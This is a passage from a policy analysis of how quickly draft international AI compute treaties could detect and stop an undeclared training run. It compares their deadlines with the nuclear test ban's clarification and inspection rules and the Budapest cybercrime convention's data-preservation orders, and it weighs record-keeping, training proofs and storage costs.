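| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 40 years | 4 years | 146 days |

A five-day reply therefore comes too late to prevent a breach on 10,000 chips, but on 1,000 chips it comes more than three weeks before the limit is reached. About 5,800 H100-equivalents would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in five days, and about 580 would reach the post-training limit in the same time. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents but is unsure about those of 1,000, so a cluster could escape notice and still exceed a limit before the reply is due.

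Real runs could be faster than the table suggests, because H100s perform 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed. MIRI assumes 8-bit training when it calculates that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The drafts count each 8-bit operation in full, so switching to 8-bit training can halve the time needed to reach the limit. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would then pass the training limit after 35 hours, one hour before the requested state had to acknowledge the question.

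Progress in training methods also shortens training times. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a model that now takes 2.9 days to train on 10,000 chips would take about eight hours. Both drafts restrict research that makes training more efficient, partly to prevent this. Without those restrictions, a treaty's reply deadline would become less adequate each year unless the parties kept lowering the FLOP limits or shortening the deadline.

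Runs can also take longer because large clusters lose time to failed chips and to communication between machines, so ten times as many chips rarely finish a job in a tenth of the time. The largest runs can take months. On 100,000 chips, Grok 4's compute would take 146 days. The Convention's ten days are 7% of that time, and the drafts' five days are about 3%.

### Published run lengths

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, based on 38 models. It expects training times to stop growing at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027 (estimated range 2025 to 2029). If violators behaved like ordinary developers, even a ten-day reply would usually arrive in time to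 stop them from finishing.

But a state planning a secret training run has a reason to hurry that ordinary developers lack, because every extra day increases the chance that someone notices. It would want to use more chips for less time. Clusters large enough for this exist or are under construction. Epoch AI lists a data centre in New Carlisle with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, it could do all of Grok 4's training in 21 days, one day less than the Convention's two rounds of answers can take.

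Trinity Large, a model from the American start-up Arcee AI, is a useful example because its training compute is close to the drafts' limit. Arcee AI trained it on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. According to The Decoder, training took 33 days and cost about 20 million dollars. The model has about 400 billion parameters (weights) but uses only about 13 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* page, it was trained on 17 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

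A run like this would cross the 10²⁴ limit around day 25. If a question were asked on day 1, the drafts would require a reply by day 6, and even the Convention's second answer would come on day 23, just before the breach. Utilization in this run was low. Each B300 averaged about 230 trillion useful operations per second, less than an H100 at 40% utilization, although the B300 is newer and much faster. An operator who used these chips more efficiently would have finished sooner.

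Smaller runs finish much sooner. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes training a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 hours on 160 chips. By the same rule of thumb, this took 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the level at which the drafts require a report.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, leaves even less time. Developers generally apply it after the main training run, so the drafts' lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trained models to operate computers, reports two runs of about five days each, one on 192 chips and one on 512. Either would have ended around the day the reply was due. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports runs of 16 to 44 hours on 256 H100s with a 32-billion-parameter model.

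Most of these runs would probably have been legal under the drafts. The larger *CUA-Gym* run used 61,440 chip-hours, or about 9 × 10²² FLOP if every chip were an H100 at 40% utilization. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a single run of 100,000 chip-hours, which under the same assumptions is 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, above the post-training limit. That run would take 16 days on 256 chips, or ten hours on 10,000 chips if the work could be split across that many.

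*CUA-Gym* also reports that most of the cost went into the model's attempts at the tasks, during which the chips assigned to training sat comparatively idle. These attempts are inference, and although the drafts count reinforcement learning as training, they do not specify whether operations spent on attempts count towards the limit. An operator could leave them out in good faith while an inspector included them, and their totals might fall on opposite sides of 10²³. Five days of correspondence will not settle this disagreement if the treaty does not specify which operations count.

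### The time budget

Suppose the monitors record a reading that doesn't fit a declaration, and an undeclared run is the cause. To stop the run in time, the parties have to satisfy this condition:

Detection + reply + judgment + hold < time left in the run

Detection is the time until someone recognises the reading as an anomaly and raises it. Reply is the time the requested state takes to answer, and judgment is the time the responsible body takes to decide whether the answer is good enough. Hold is the delay between an order to stop and the moment the chips actually stop. The time left follows from the training formula:

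Time left = (FLOP at which the run must stop − FLOP already done) ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization)

On 1,000 H100-equivalents, a new run takes 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If detection takes one day and the reply five, the Council has 23 days to judge the answer and enforce a stop. On 10,000, the run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.9 days, before the reply is due. By day 5, when the reply is due if someone raised the anomaly as soon as the run started, the run has reached 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

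The result also depends on what the parties want to prevent. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips would take 146 days. If detection takes a week, the reply five days, judgment two weeks and the hold a day, the chips stop on day 27, with more than 80% of the training still to do. By then the run has used about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 90 times the drafts' limit, and the operator has checkpoints of a model trained with that much compute. The procedure stops the operator from completing the planned model, but to prevent the violation it would have had to stop the chips within seven hours of the run's start.

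No foreign ministry can investigate a data centre and send a considered reply in seven hours. Shortening the deadline from five days to two or three would help with clusters of around 10,000 chips, at the risk of hasty and mistaken answers, but not with clusters of 100,000. For these, the hold has to come before the reply, so that the run makes no progress while the states correspond. Only detection and the hold then have to fit into the time left. Someone would need authority to order the hold without waiting for a Council vote. The power-off rule in the book's treaty might provide that authority, on a generous reading. Under MIRI's agreement, the suspected state could veto the order if it sat on the Council.

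An early hold is expensive if the anomaly turns out to have an innocent explanation. At Arcee AI's price of roughly $20 million for 33 days on 2,048 chips, five idle days would cost about $3 million, or about $15 million for a cluster of 10,000 such chips. A secretariat that stopped a cluster after every false alarm would soon lose its members' support.

Article VII in both drafts allows the technical staff to limit how fast chips calculate or exchange data, which is a way to gain time without stopping the chips. MIRI notes that training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so slow connections can hinder training while leaving inference largely usable. If such a limit cut the utilization of a hidden training run from 40% to 4%, 10,000 chips would need 29 days instead of 2.9 to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would again leave time for a five-day reply. The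 4% is illustrative, and the real figure would depend on the cluster and on how well engineers learned to train over slow connections. Both drafts restrict research into distributed training, which could teach engineers how to do this.

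## The nuclear test ban: deadlines set for evidence that decays

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including civilian ones. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it provides for a conference of all members, an Executive Council (here with 51 seats) and a Technical Secretariat. It also provides for its own International Monitoring System, a network of 337 stations and laboratories that record tremors, sound waves in air and water, and traces of radioactivity. The treaty is not yet in force, but a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, already runs most of the network.

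The nuclear test ban treaty is the closest precedent for a fast clarification procedure, because some evidence of an underground test starts to fade as soon as the bomb goes off.

### Six days instead of 22

Article IV, as printed in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), sets out nearly the same sequence of questions as the Convention, but gives a state only 48 hours to answer another state. If the requesting state then turns to the Council, the Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the requested state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has 24 hours to pass the answer back. The two rounds take at most six days if the requesting state turns to the Council immediately after the first.

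| Step | Test ban | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a direct question | 48 hours | 10 days |
| Answer through the Council, including forwarding | 4 days | 12 days |
| Both rounds, one after the other | 6 days | 22 days |
| Council's time to vote on an inspection | 96 hours | 12 hours |
| Inspectors reach the country | Within 6 days of the request | "Minimum time possible" |
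| Inspectors gain access or start work | Within 72 hours of arrival | Within 108 hours of arrival (undeclared site) |
| Longest inspection | 60 days, or 130 with an extension | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |

A 48-hour deadline for replies would also suit some training runs. A run on 10,000 chips reaches the draft AI treaties' training limit in 2.9 days. If someone raised the anomaly as soon as that run began, the deadline would leave about 22 hours to judge the answer and stop the chips.

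A state may be less able to give a useful answer about chips within 48 hours. A government knows whether it has exploded a nuclear bomb, and it usually has its own seismic records to send. But it would have to ask a private company's engineers before it could explain missing chip-hours.

After the second answer, the treaty, like the Convention, sets no deadline for further clarification or a Council meeting. But a state can request an inspection at any time, and every step after the request has a deadline.

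### From request to inspection

An inspection request must be based on data from the monitoring system, technical information that a state has lawfully gathered by its own means, or both, so an informant's word would not be enough. The Director-General must acknowledge the request within two hours, pass it to the suspected state within six hours and send it to all members within 24 hours.

The Director-General must also ask the suspected state for an explanation immediately, and the state has 72 hours to reply. The Council has to decide within 96 hours of the inspection request. If the question takes six hours to reach the state and the state uses all its time, the Council has 18 hours left to consider the answer. Meanwhile the Secretariat prepares the inspection without knowing whether the Council will approve it.

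This overlap is necessary because inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request, not of the vote. If the Council takes its full four days to vote, only two remain. The inspected state then has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the inspection area, and the inspectors must begin work within 72 hours of landing. They can therefore be at work within nine days of the request, even if the suspected state answers poorly or not at all.

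Up to 40 inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The inspection can last 60 days from the Council's approval, and a majority of the Council can add another 70. The Convention's 84 hours would be far too short, since the team may have to find a cavity deep under a desert or a mountain range.

### Votes to start and votes to stop

An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members vote for it. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote. If both have seats, 49 members can vote, and 20 of them can block the inspection by abstaining or staying away. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, opponents need 31 votes out of 41 to stop a challenge inspection.

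Governments that do nothing because they want to avoid a quarrel help the suspected state under the test ban, but the requesting state under the Convention. The deadlines also put pressure on different states. Under the test ban, the requesting state has four days to win 30 votes for an inspection, while under the Convention the suspected state has only 12 hours to find 31 votes against one.

The test ban's caution is defensible because earthquakes happen constantly and an inspection can bring dozens of foreigners into a sensitive military area for months. The treaty also discourages careless requests more strongly than the Convention does. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

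Once on the ground, inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection continues unless a majority of all members (26) votes within 72 hours to end it. The suspected state's supporters can block an inspection at the start by abstaining, but they have to win a vote to end one already under way. Drilling and the 70-day extension still need a majority in favour.

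For AI compute, the choice depends on how common false alarms are and how much an inspection burdens an innocent operator. The book's draft treaty, which requires eight votes out of 15 to start an inspection, is closer to the test ban. The vote protects operators from inspections prompted by a rival's curiosity, but it delays action while governments decide.

### Why the haste

An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity in the rock. As the cavity begins to collapse it causes small aftershocks, which quickly become rarer and weaker. The explosion also produces radioactive gases, some of which usually seep to the surface through cracks. Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*, gives the half-lives of the two that inspectors look for: 5.24 days for xenon-133 and 35 days for argon-37. A half-life is the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays, so the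 share left after any number of days is:

Share left = ½^(days elapsed ÷ half-life)

After ten days, or 1.91 half-lives, about 27% of the xenon-133 remains (½^1.91 ≈ 0.27). The table shows the same calculation for the test ban's 48-hour reply and the Convention's second answer on day 22.

| Days after the explosion | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 96% |
| 10 | 27% | 82% |
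| 22 | 5% | 65% |

If a state requested an inspection on the day of the explosion, inspectors would be at work by day 9, when 30% of the xenon-133 remains. If the state first went through both rounds of questions, inspectors would start by day 15, with 14% left. If the Convention's 22 days of questions came before the same inspection instead, inspectors might not start until day 31, with less than 2% left.

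Inspectors' ability to detect a small remainder of xenon depends on how much gas escaped and how much xenon is already in the air, since plants that make medical isotopes also release it. A fully contained explosion may leak nothing, so finding no gas does not prove there was no test.

The treaty's rules on methods broadly match the order in which evidence disappears. In the first 25 days, inspectors may listen for aftershocks, measure radioactivity and take samples. They may use ground radar and magnetic surveys only after the inspection has passed the 25-day review. Those methods look for tunnels, cables and cavities, which will still be there. The permitted methods also go from less to more intrusive, which was probably easier for governments to accept.

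### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

Early on 16 August 1997, a magnitude 3.5 tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Russia had signed the test ban eleven months earlier. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, CIA analysts at first told senior American officials that the tremor came from a nuclear explosion. They had some reason for suspicion, since the CIA later said in a statement that an outside panel agreed with it that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August.

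The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* records that the United States, Norway and Finland asked Russia to explain a suspected nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya. On 28 August, the day the Washington Times reported the suspicion, Russia's atomic energy minister called the event "an ordinary earthquake" under the Kara Sea, 60 miles from the islands, according to the foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997).

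Seismic data had placed the tremor at sea from the first day. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) describes how a prototype of the treaty's data centre located it automatically about an hour after it happened, even though the nearest station in the network was out of order. Experts at the centre checked the result a few days later. Every plausible estimate of the location was offshore, in water about 400 metres deep, where nobody could have drilled a test shaft without a large and visible operation.

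More evidence came from a station in northern Finland, outside the treaty's network, that had also recorded a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast compressional waves, called P waves, and slower shear waves, called S waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. In 1997 the gap was about eight seconds longer than in 1990, so the source was farther away than the test site. The P waves were also weak compared with the S waves, as is typical of earthquakes. An aftershock about four hours later was strong enough for distant stations to detect. A small nuclear test there would not have caused one that strong, which is why inspectors looking for a test's aftershocks need to put their instruments close by.

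The US government took much longer to reach a conclusion. At the end of August, State and Defense Department spokesmen still described the event as having "explosive characteristics". By 19 September, Nilsen (1997) reported that a classified US Air Force study had found it was most likely a small earthquake, but later that month another official still called it "unresolved". The government gave its official verdict on 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Accepts 'Seismic Event' Was Not Russian Test* (1997). The CIA's panel found that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but could not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Richards and Kim were sure that it was an earthquake. The difference did not matter for the treaty, which bans only nuclear explosions.

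Most of the 80 days therefore went on judging the evidence, and a deadline for Russia's reply would have saved little time. Russia's explanation of 28 August was probably right, but American officials had no reason to take Russia's word for it. The best evidence came from instruments that Russia did not control. Richards and Kim count more than 10,000 seismographic stations worldwide, run mostly for earthquake research, whose data can supplement the treaty's own. Nothing comparable exists for data centres. Unless an agreement puts meters on the chips and the network lines, outsiders will have little besides the requested state's own records to check its answer against.

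The case also shows the risk of acting too quickly. Under the test ban, an inspection area can be at most 50 kilometres across in any direction. The tremor was 100 to 130 kilometres from the test site, so if the Council had rushed inspectors to the site, they would have searched the wrong place.

### Deadlines tried only in exercises

The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, wrote in *Less testing was a choice* that nine of those ratifications were still missing in August 2026, including those of the United States, China, Iran and Israel. Russia is also among the nine, having withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports 188 signatories, but signing does not bring the inspection rules into effect. In a 2026 interview, Elena Chernenko of the Russian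 newspaper Kommersant asked Floyd about an American accusation that China had tested in secret, which China denies. No state can demand an inspection to settle the matter until the treaty takes effect. Floyd said that the network can detect explosions of 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere, and that below this size the treaty depends on its other tools, including clarification and inspections.

No state has therefore had to answer within the treaty's 48-hour deadline, and no Council has voted on a real request. The evidence on timing comes from large field exercises. The CTBTO held the first in Kazakhstan in 2008.

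The second exercise took place in Jordan in 2014, with an invented country, Maridia, as the suspect. The scenario began with a tremor and a xenon detection on 28 October. *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (Kimball, 2014) reports that another invented state requested an inspection five days later and that the team was setting up its base on day 10. Mackby dates the start of fieldwork to 11 November, which was day 14. The treaty would have allowed six days after the request for the journey and three more before work began, so the inspectors met the deadline with no time to spare.

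They did so in favourable conditions. They had to move 150 tonnes of equipment and around 200 experts from Austria within the six days, but the CTBTO's *high level group observes ife14s field activities* mentions around four years of preparation, whereas a real request would come without warning. The organisers also cut the first phase of the inspection from 25 days to ten, so the exercise gives little evidence of how a team would use the full period. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who helped write the scenario, thought the team needed to upload and process its data faster.

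Maridia's representatives tried to slow the inspection. When the inspectors wanted to bring in machines that sample gas from several metres underground, Maridia replied that permission would usually take three weeks. It also closed off part of an old quarry, citing security risks. The machines arrived on day 29, a few days late, and by day 35 the team had several significant finds of xenon at the quarry. By then only 1% of any xenon-133 from the day of the tremor would have remained. Nobody had exploded a bomb, so these finds do not prove that a real team would detect so little gas.

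Maridia never accepted the result. It blamed an earthquake for the tremor and a medical isotope plant for the xenon that the monitoring stations had detected. The inspectors noted a discrepancy between that explanation and their findings, but the treaty allows only the member states to judge whether there was a violation.

The third exercise runs from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia, with about 250 experts and again some 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Its evaluators have not yet published their findings. As a test of short notice, it has the same weakness as the Jordan exercise, because the CTBTO (2025) announced the place and dates almost eleven months in advance.

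### Decay and deletion

No state can make xenon-133 decay faster, so negotiators setting a reply deadline can calculate that 23% of the gas would decay within 48 hours and 73% within ten days. Inspectors who know the date of an explosion can also work out how much gas a sample would have contained on the first day. A guilty state can still delay the inspectors, as Maridia did, and after a three-week wait for a permit, only 6% of the xenon-133 would remain. The treaty limits this loss by setting deadlines for the inspectors to arrive and start work.

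Because computer data have no half-life, negotiators cannot calculate how much evidence will be left after two days or ten. A checkpoint can last for years on a disk, or the operator can delete it a minute after someone asks about it. Even a one-hour reply deadline would protect the files only if the operator already had a duty to keep them when the question arrived.

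## The cybercrime convention: preserving computer data before explaining it

Evidence of computer crime can also disappear at any moment. An internet company may delete a log long before a foreign prosecutor's request for it has gone through two justice ministries and a translator. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, deals with this in two steps. The authorities first order whoever holds the data to keep it unchanged, and later decide whether anyone else may see it. The Council of Europe is a legal and human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, and states outside Europe, including the United States, Japan and Australia, have also joined the convention.

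### Keeping data and handing them over

Article 16 requires each member to give its authorities the power to have specified computer data preserved quickly, particularly data at risk of loss or alteration. The holder must then keep the data intact for as long as necessary, up to 90 days, while the authorities seek disclosure. Members may allow renewals, and must be able to require the holder to keep the order secret so that a suspect doesn't hear of it.

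A preservation order alone does not let the police read the data, since disclosure requires a separate production order under Article 18. This makes the preservation order easier to obey, because an email company can copy a mailbox in minutes without first deciding whether the police have a right to its contents.

Article 16 covers only data that a computer has already stored. It doesn't require a company to create records or to keep all its data in case someone asks for it, so a company that never logged a connection has no record of it to preserve.

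Article 17 allows a small amount of early disclosure. It covers traffic data, which show a communication's origin, destination, route, time and size, but not its contents. If a message passed through several companies, the police may at first know only one of them. That company must quickly disclose enough traffic data to identify the others, so that the police can send them preservation orders too.

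Under Article 29, a state can ask another state to preserve data held there if it intends to make a formal request for the data later. It must specify the offence, the data, how the two are connected and why preservation is necessary. The other state must preserve the data for at least 60 days and, if the formal request arrives in that time, keep preserving the data until it decides on the request. This 60-day minimum protects the requesting state, unlike the 90-day maximum for a single domestic order under Article 16, which protects the data holder.

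The requested state usually has to preserve the data even if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, although members may reserve an exception for some offences. The requested state may also refuse if it considers the offence political or thinks preserving the data would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

Article 35 requires every member to have a contact point that is open 24 hours a day, seven days a week, with trained and equipped staff. The contact point must help arrange data preservation, or carry it out itself if national law allows.

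### Months to hand over

The treaty requires preservation to be "expeditious" but sets no number of hours. A committee of its members reviewed the preservation articles in reports from 2012 and 2015, which appear in the Council of Europe's *Assessing the implementation of the Budapest Convention*. In the Council of Europe's *The mutual legal assistance provisions of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2014), the same committee examined the later handover of data and found that response times of six to 24 months "appear to be the norm". Most states kept no statistics, so this range is based on officials' answers to a questionnaire, not on measurements. The committee also found that authorities abandoned many requests. Police forces exchanged information informally about ten to 50 times as often, but courts frequently could not use it as evidence.

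Replies to the questionnaire show why early preservation matters. The United States reported that if nobody has asked for preservation, the data are probably gone by the time the formal request arrives. Britain complained that it did not know whether the data it wanted still existed. In several countries, nobody told the contact points whether a formal request had followed, so they could not tell whether the data were still needed. The committee recommended that states always confirm receipt of a request. It also wanted a record of how long each state preserves data for others.

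A state that relied on successive 90-day orders would need two renewals to cover a six-month wait and eight to cover 24 months. In principle, Article 29 makes these renewals unnecessary, because a formal request extends the preservation until the requested state decides on it. The requesting state still has to submit that request within the 60 days of preservation it is guaranteed.

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) would shorten the handover. An authority could order a company in another member state directly to provide subscriber information, such as a customer's name and address. If the company hasn't complied after 30 days, or after a longer period set in the order, the authority has to go through the company's government. That government must make reasonable efforts to serve the order within 45 days, and the company then has 20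 days to return subscriber information or 45 to return traffic data. The government route can therefore take 65 days for subscriber information or 90 for traffic data, plus the time to pass the data on.

In emergencies, contact points may request any stored data and must receive a decision on a "rapidly expedited basis", but the protocol again sets no number of hours. It defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, so an unexplained meter reading would be unlikely to qualify. The fixed deadlines also don't cover the contents of files, which are most of the evidence in cases involving AI compute.

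Negotiators took four years and more than 90 meetings to agree on the protocol, according to Eurojust's *The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2024). In November 2025 the Council of Europe's cybercrime committee was still urging members to ratify it so that it could enter into force.

### When the suspect holds the evidence

The cybercrime convention separates preserving data from handing it over, and an AI agreement could do the same with almost no changes. A foreign ministry may need several days to explain missing chip-hours, but an operator can stop deleting files within an hour, and doing so admits nothing about why the chip-hours are missing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no duty to preserve data during the ten days it allows for a response.

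An equivalent of Article 17 would also be useful. A company that rents out chips may know who ordered a job and which other sites exchanged data with it, but nothing about the model. If the company had to identify them at once, the secretariat could send preservation orders to the customer and the other sites before they deleted anything. This would help especially when several data centres train one model together.

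Other parts of the treaty fit AI badly because it was written for typical cybercrime cases, in which two governments are pursuing a criminal and the evidence is with a company that has no stake in the outcome. In a dispute over declared compute, the requested state may be responsible for the violation. The operator who receives the order may have committed the violation, in which case secrecy rules cannot help because the suspect holds the evidence.

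The grounds for refusal are also too broad. A government would surely argue that its largest AI cluster involves national security, and the Budapest Convention lets each state judge that for itself. An AI agreement would have to stop states from refusing preservation on this ground, but could let them refuse disclosure on some version of it. Even then, a preservation order can only protect data that still exists when the order arrives, so the shortest-lived data needs protection before anyone has a question about it.

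### What a training run leaves behind

The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates based on how operators usually run their clusters. Any operator can choose different settings.

| Trace | Usual holder | Lifetime without an order | Who else could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in chip memory | Operator | Seconds | Nobody, until someone saves a copy |
| Checkpoints | Operator or its customer | Hours to weeks; years for the final model | Secretariat or a neutral storage company, as a sealed copy |
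| Job-scheduler logs | Operator | An hour to years | Secretariat |
| Network records | Operator and telecoms company | Contents: usually never stored; summaries: days to months | Telecoms company, or secretariat with its own taps |
| Power readings | Operator and electricity company | Detailed: days to weeks; billing data: years | Electricity company, or secretariat with its own meters |
| Training code | Developer | Years | Neutral storage company |
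| Training data | Developer | Months to years; their exact order may be lost after the run | Neutral storage company; data suppliers hold parts |

The weights in a chip's working memory change with every training step, and the memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. If a secretariat immediately cut the power to a suspicious cluster, it would destroy the most direct evidence of what the chips were doing, so the operator should save a checkpoint first. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the size of Trinity Large, a full checkpoint is about 5.6 terabytes in a common training set-up. At 100 gigabytes per second, saving it would take about a minute.

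Checkpoints survive a shutdown, but developers often let software delete all but the latest few to free space. An honest developer may therefore be unable to produce last week's checkpoints.

Logs from the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, can show who started a job, when, and on how many chips. How long these logs last depends heavily on the software. Slurm, which is common on scientific clusters, keeps job records indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. Kubernetes, which many cloud companies use, deletes its event records after one hour by default, although operators often copy them elsewhere. Prometheus, a common program for collecting readings such as power use, keeps them for 15 days by default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, the second answer may come on day 22, a week after Prometheus would have deleted those readings.

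Outside companies have only limited evidence of how a site used its chips. An electricity company's bills show how much power the site drew, perhaps for every quarter of an hour, but not which chips used it. A telecoms company can record how much data crossed its lines, but not the traffic between chips inside the building. These records are still useful because the operator can't edit them. If the logs show idle chips during a week in which the site drew full power, the operator needs to explain the discrepancy.

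Developers usually keep training code and data because they want to use them again. But to repeat a run closely, a verifier also needs the order in which the model received the data, the software versions and the random seeds (the starting numbers for the software's random choices). A developer who doesn't record these details may not be able to recover them later.

### Snapshots, training proofs and reruns

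Yonadav Shavit set out the basic scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He proposed that software built into each AI chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights were produced. Shavit also wanted governments to track sales of chips, so that nobody could collect large numbers of chips that lack the software.

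The chip only has to keep a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint like those the network taps described earlier would also record, while the developer keeps the full weights. When an inspector asks about a snapshot, the developer produces the checkpoint and the training record that leads to it. The inspector then checks that the checkpoint's hash matches the one on the chip, so the developer can't substitute different weights.

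Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a hidden run uses 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips and each of those 1,000 takes at least one snapshot during the run. If inspectors pick 30 chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%.

A snapshot shows what was in memory at one moment but not how it got there. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced the "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The developer hands over a training transcript containing the data in the order used, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier checks whether these are consistent with one another.

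One of their tests relies on the fact that a model fits examples unusually well just after training on them, an advantage that fades as training continues. If the transcript lists certain data just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should do better on that data than on comparable data it has not yet seen. Another method has the developer commit to a random seed in advance, so that nobody can choose a convenient one later. In their experiments, the tests caught a wide variety of false transcripts, including every attack known from earlier research on proofs of training. None of the experiments used a model close to the size that a treaty would limit.

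The most direct check is to repeat the training between two checkpoints, as described earlier. This requires the full training state as well as the weights, because the software also stores running averages that determine the size of each adjustment to the weights.

With one checkpoint an hour, Trinity Large's 33-day training run would have 792 segments. If a tenth of them were fabricated, 29 randomly chosen segments would include at least one fabricated segment with 95% probability (1 − 0.9²⁹). Repeating them would take 3.7% of the run's computation, or about $730,000 for a run that cost $20 million. That is affordable as a response to a serious anomaly, but not as a routine check on every site.

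Most work from 2025 and 2026 takes record-keeping out of the operator's control. Shavit's snapshots require both sides to trust software inside the chip, and rival states may never agree on such a chip. Cankaya and colleagues would instead record hashes on the network lines, so the verifier only has to trust its own taps. Kimpson's current probe also sits outside the chip and records the timing and rhythm of the work, but it cannot reveal the data or the weights. Baker and colleagues would also move reruns from the operator to a cluster that both sides trust.

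These methods preserve different kinds of evidence, so an agreement would probably need several of them. Power readings show that chips were working at a certain hour, and network hashes make it possible to verify what data entered and left the building. Only checkpoints and training records can show what the chips computed. If those are lost, a secretariat can still prove that something ran but will struggle to establish whether it was prohibited.

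### What storage costs

Operators would object first to the cost of keeping so much data. The estimates below assume that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, close to what large cloud companies charge.

| Record | Amount | Cost of storing that amount for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of 792 hourly checkpoints | 25 kilobytes | Practically nothing |
| One power reading per second from each of 10,000 chips, for 90 days | 0.3 terabytes | About $20 |
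| Weights of all 792 checkpoints | 630 terabytes | About $38,000 |
| Full training state of all 792 checkpoints | 4,400 terabytes | About $270,000 |
| All traffic on a full line of 100 gigabits per second, for 90 days | 97,000 terabytes | About $5.8 million |

Keeping the full training state would add a little over 1% to the price of a run like Trinity Large's, which does not seem prohibitive. An operator could also keep only one complete checkpoint a day, but each rerun would then take 24 times as long.

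The objection is much stronger for network traffic. A large site may have many such lines, and the traffic includes what users typed, so keeping everything for 90 days would be expensive and would harm privacy. A shorter standard period, which an anomaly automatically extends, is a reasonable compromise, but it can't be arbitrarily short. The evidence survives only if

Standard storage period > time to detect the anomaly + time to deliver the order

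A power monitor raises an alarm within seconds, so storing records for a few days leaves plenty of time to order their preservation. Unexplained chip-hours can take much longer to detect. If the verifier adds up the meters once a month, records from the first day are already 30 days old when the shortfall appears. If the preservation order takes another day, the operator needs to keep records routinely for more than 31 days. With weekly totals, eight or nine days would be enough, and the operator would need to store only about a quarter as much data.

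### Secrets under seal

Companies would object more strongly to handing their weights and code to anyone. A competitor with a copy of the weights could use the model without paying for its training, and a government might fear that the secretariat employs another state's spies. Under a duty to preserve, the operator can keep the files in its own building while the secretariat holds only the hashes.

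This protects the secrets well, but the operator can still destroy the files. It is safer to have the operator encrypt a copy of the checkpoints and store it on drives in a locked room on its own site, where the secretariat's seals and cameras would show any tampering. Nobody can read the files without the key, which the parties can divide so that the operator's government and the secretariat each hold a part. If the government later refuses to contribute its part, the evidence remains intact, and the dispute is over access rather than what the files once contained.

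The parties could also divide the key among five holders, any three of whom could open the copy. The suspected state could no longer block access, but it would have to trust that no three of the others would combine against it. Few governments would accept this for their most valuable models. Storing the encrypted copies abroad is also risky, because a thief could take them and wait for the key to leak. Keeping the copy in the state's own territory and its hash abroad seems more realistic, at least at first. When the copy is opened, inspectors could repeat a segment inside a secure facility and take away only the result of the comparison.

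### Choosing what to keep

A state might also obey the order selectively, preserving the files that support its explanation and reporting that the others had already been deleted under its normal rules. The Budapest Convention offers little protection against this because it relies on the data holder having no reason to cheat and covers only the data that the request specifies. A requesting state that has seen only a strange power reading can't specify which checkpoint it wants.

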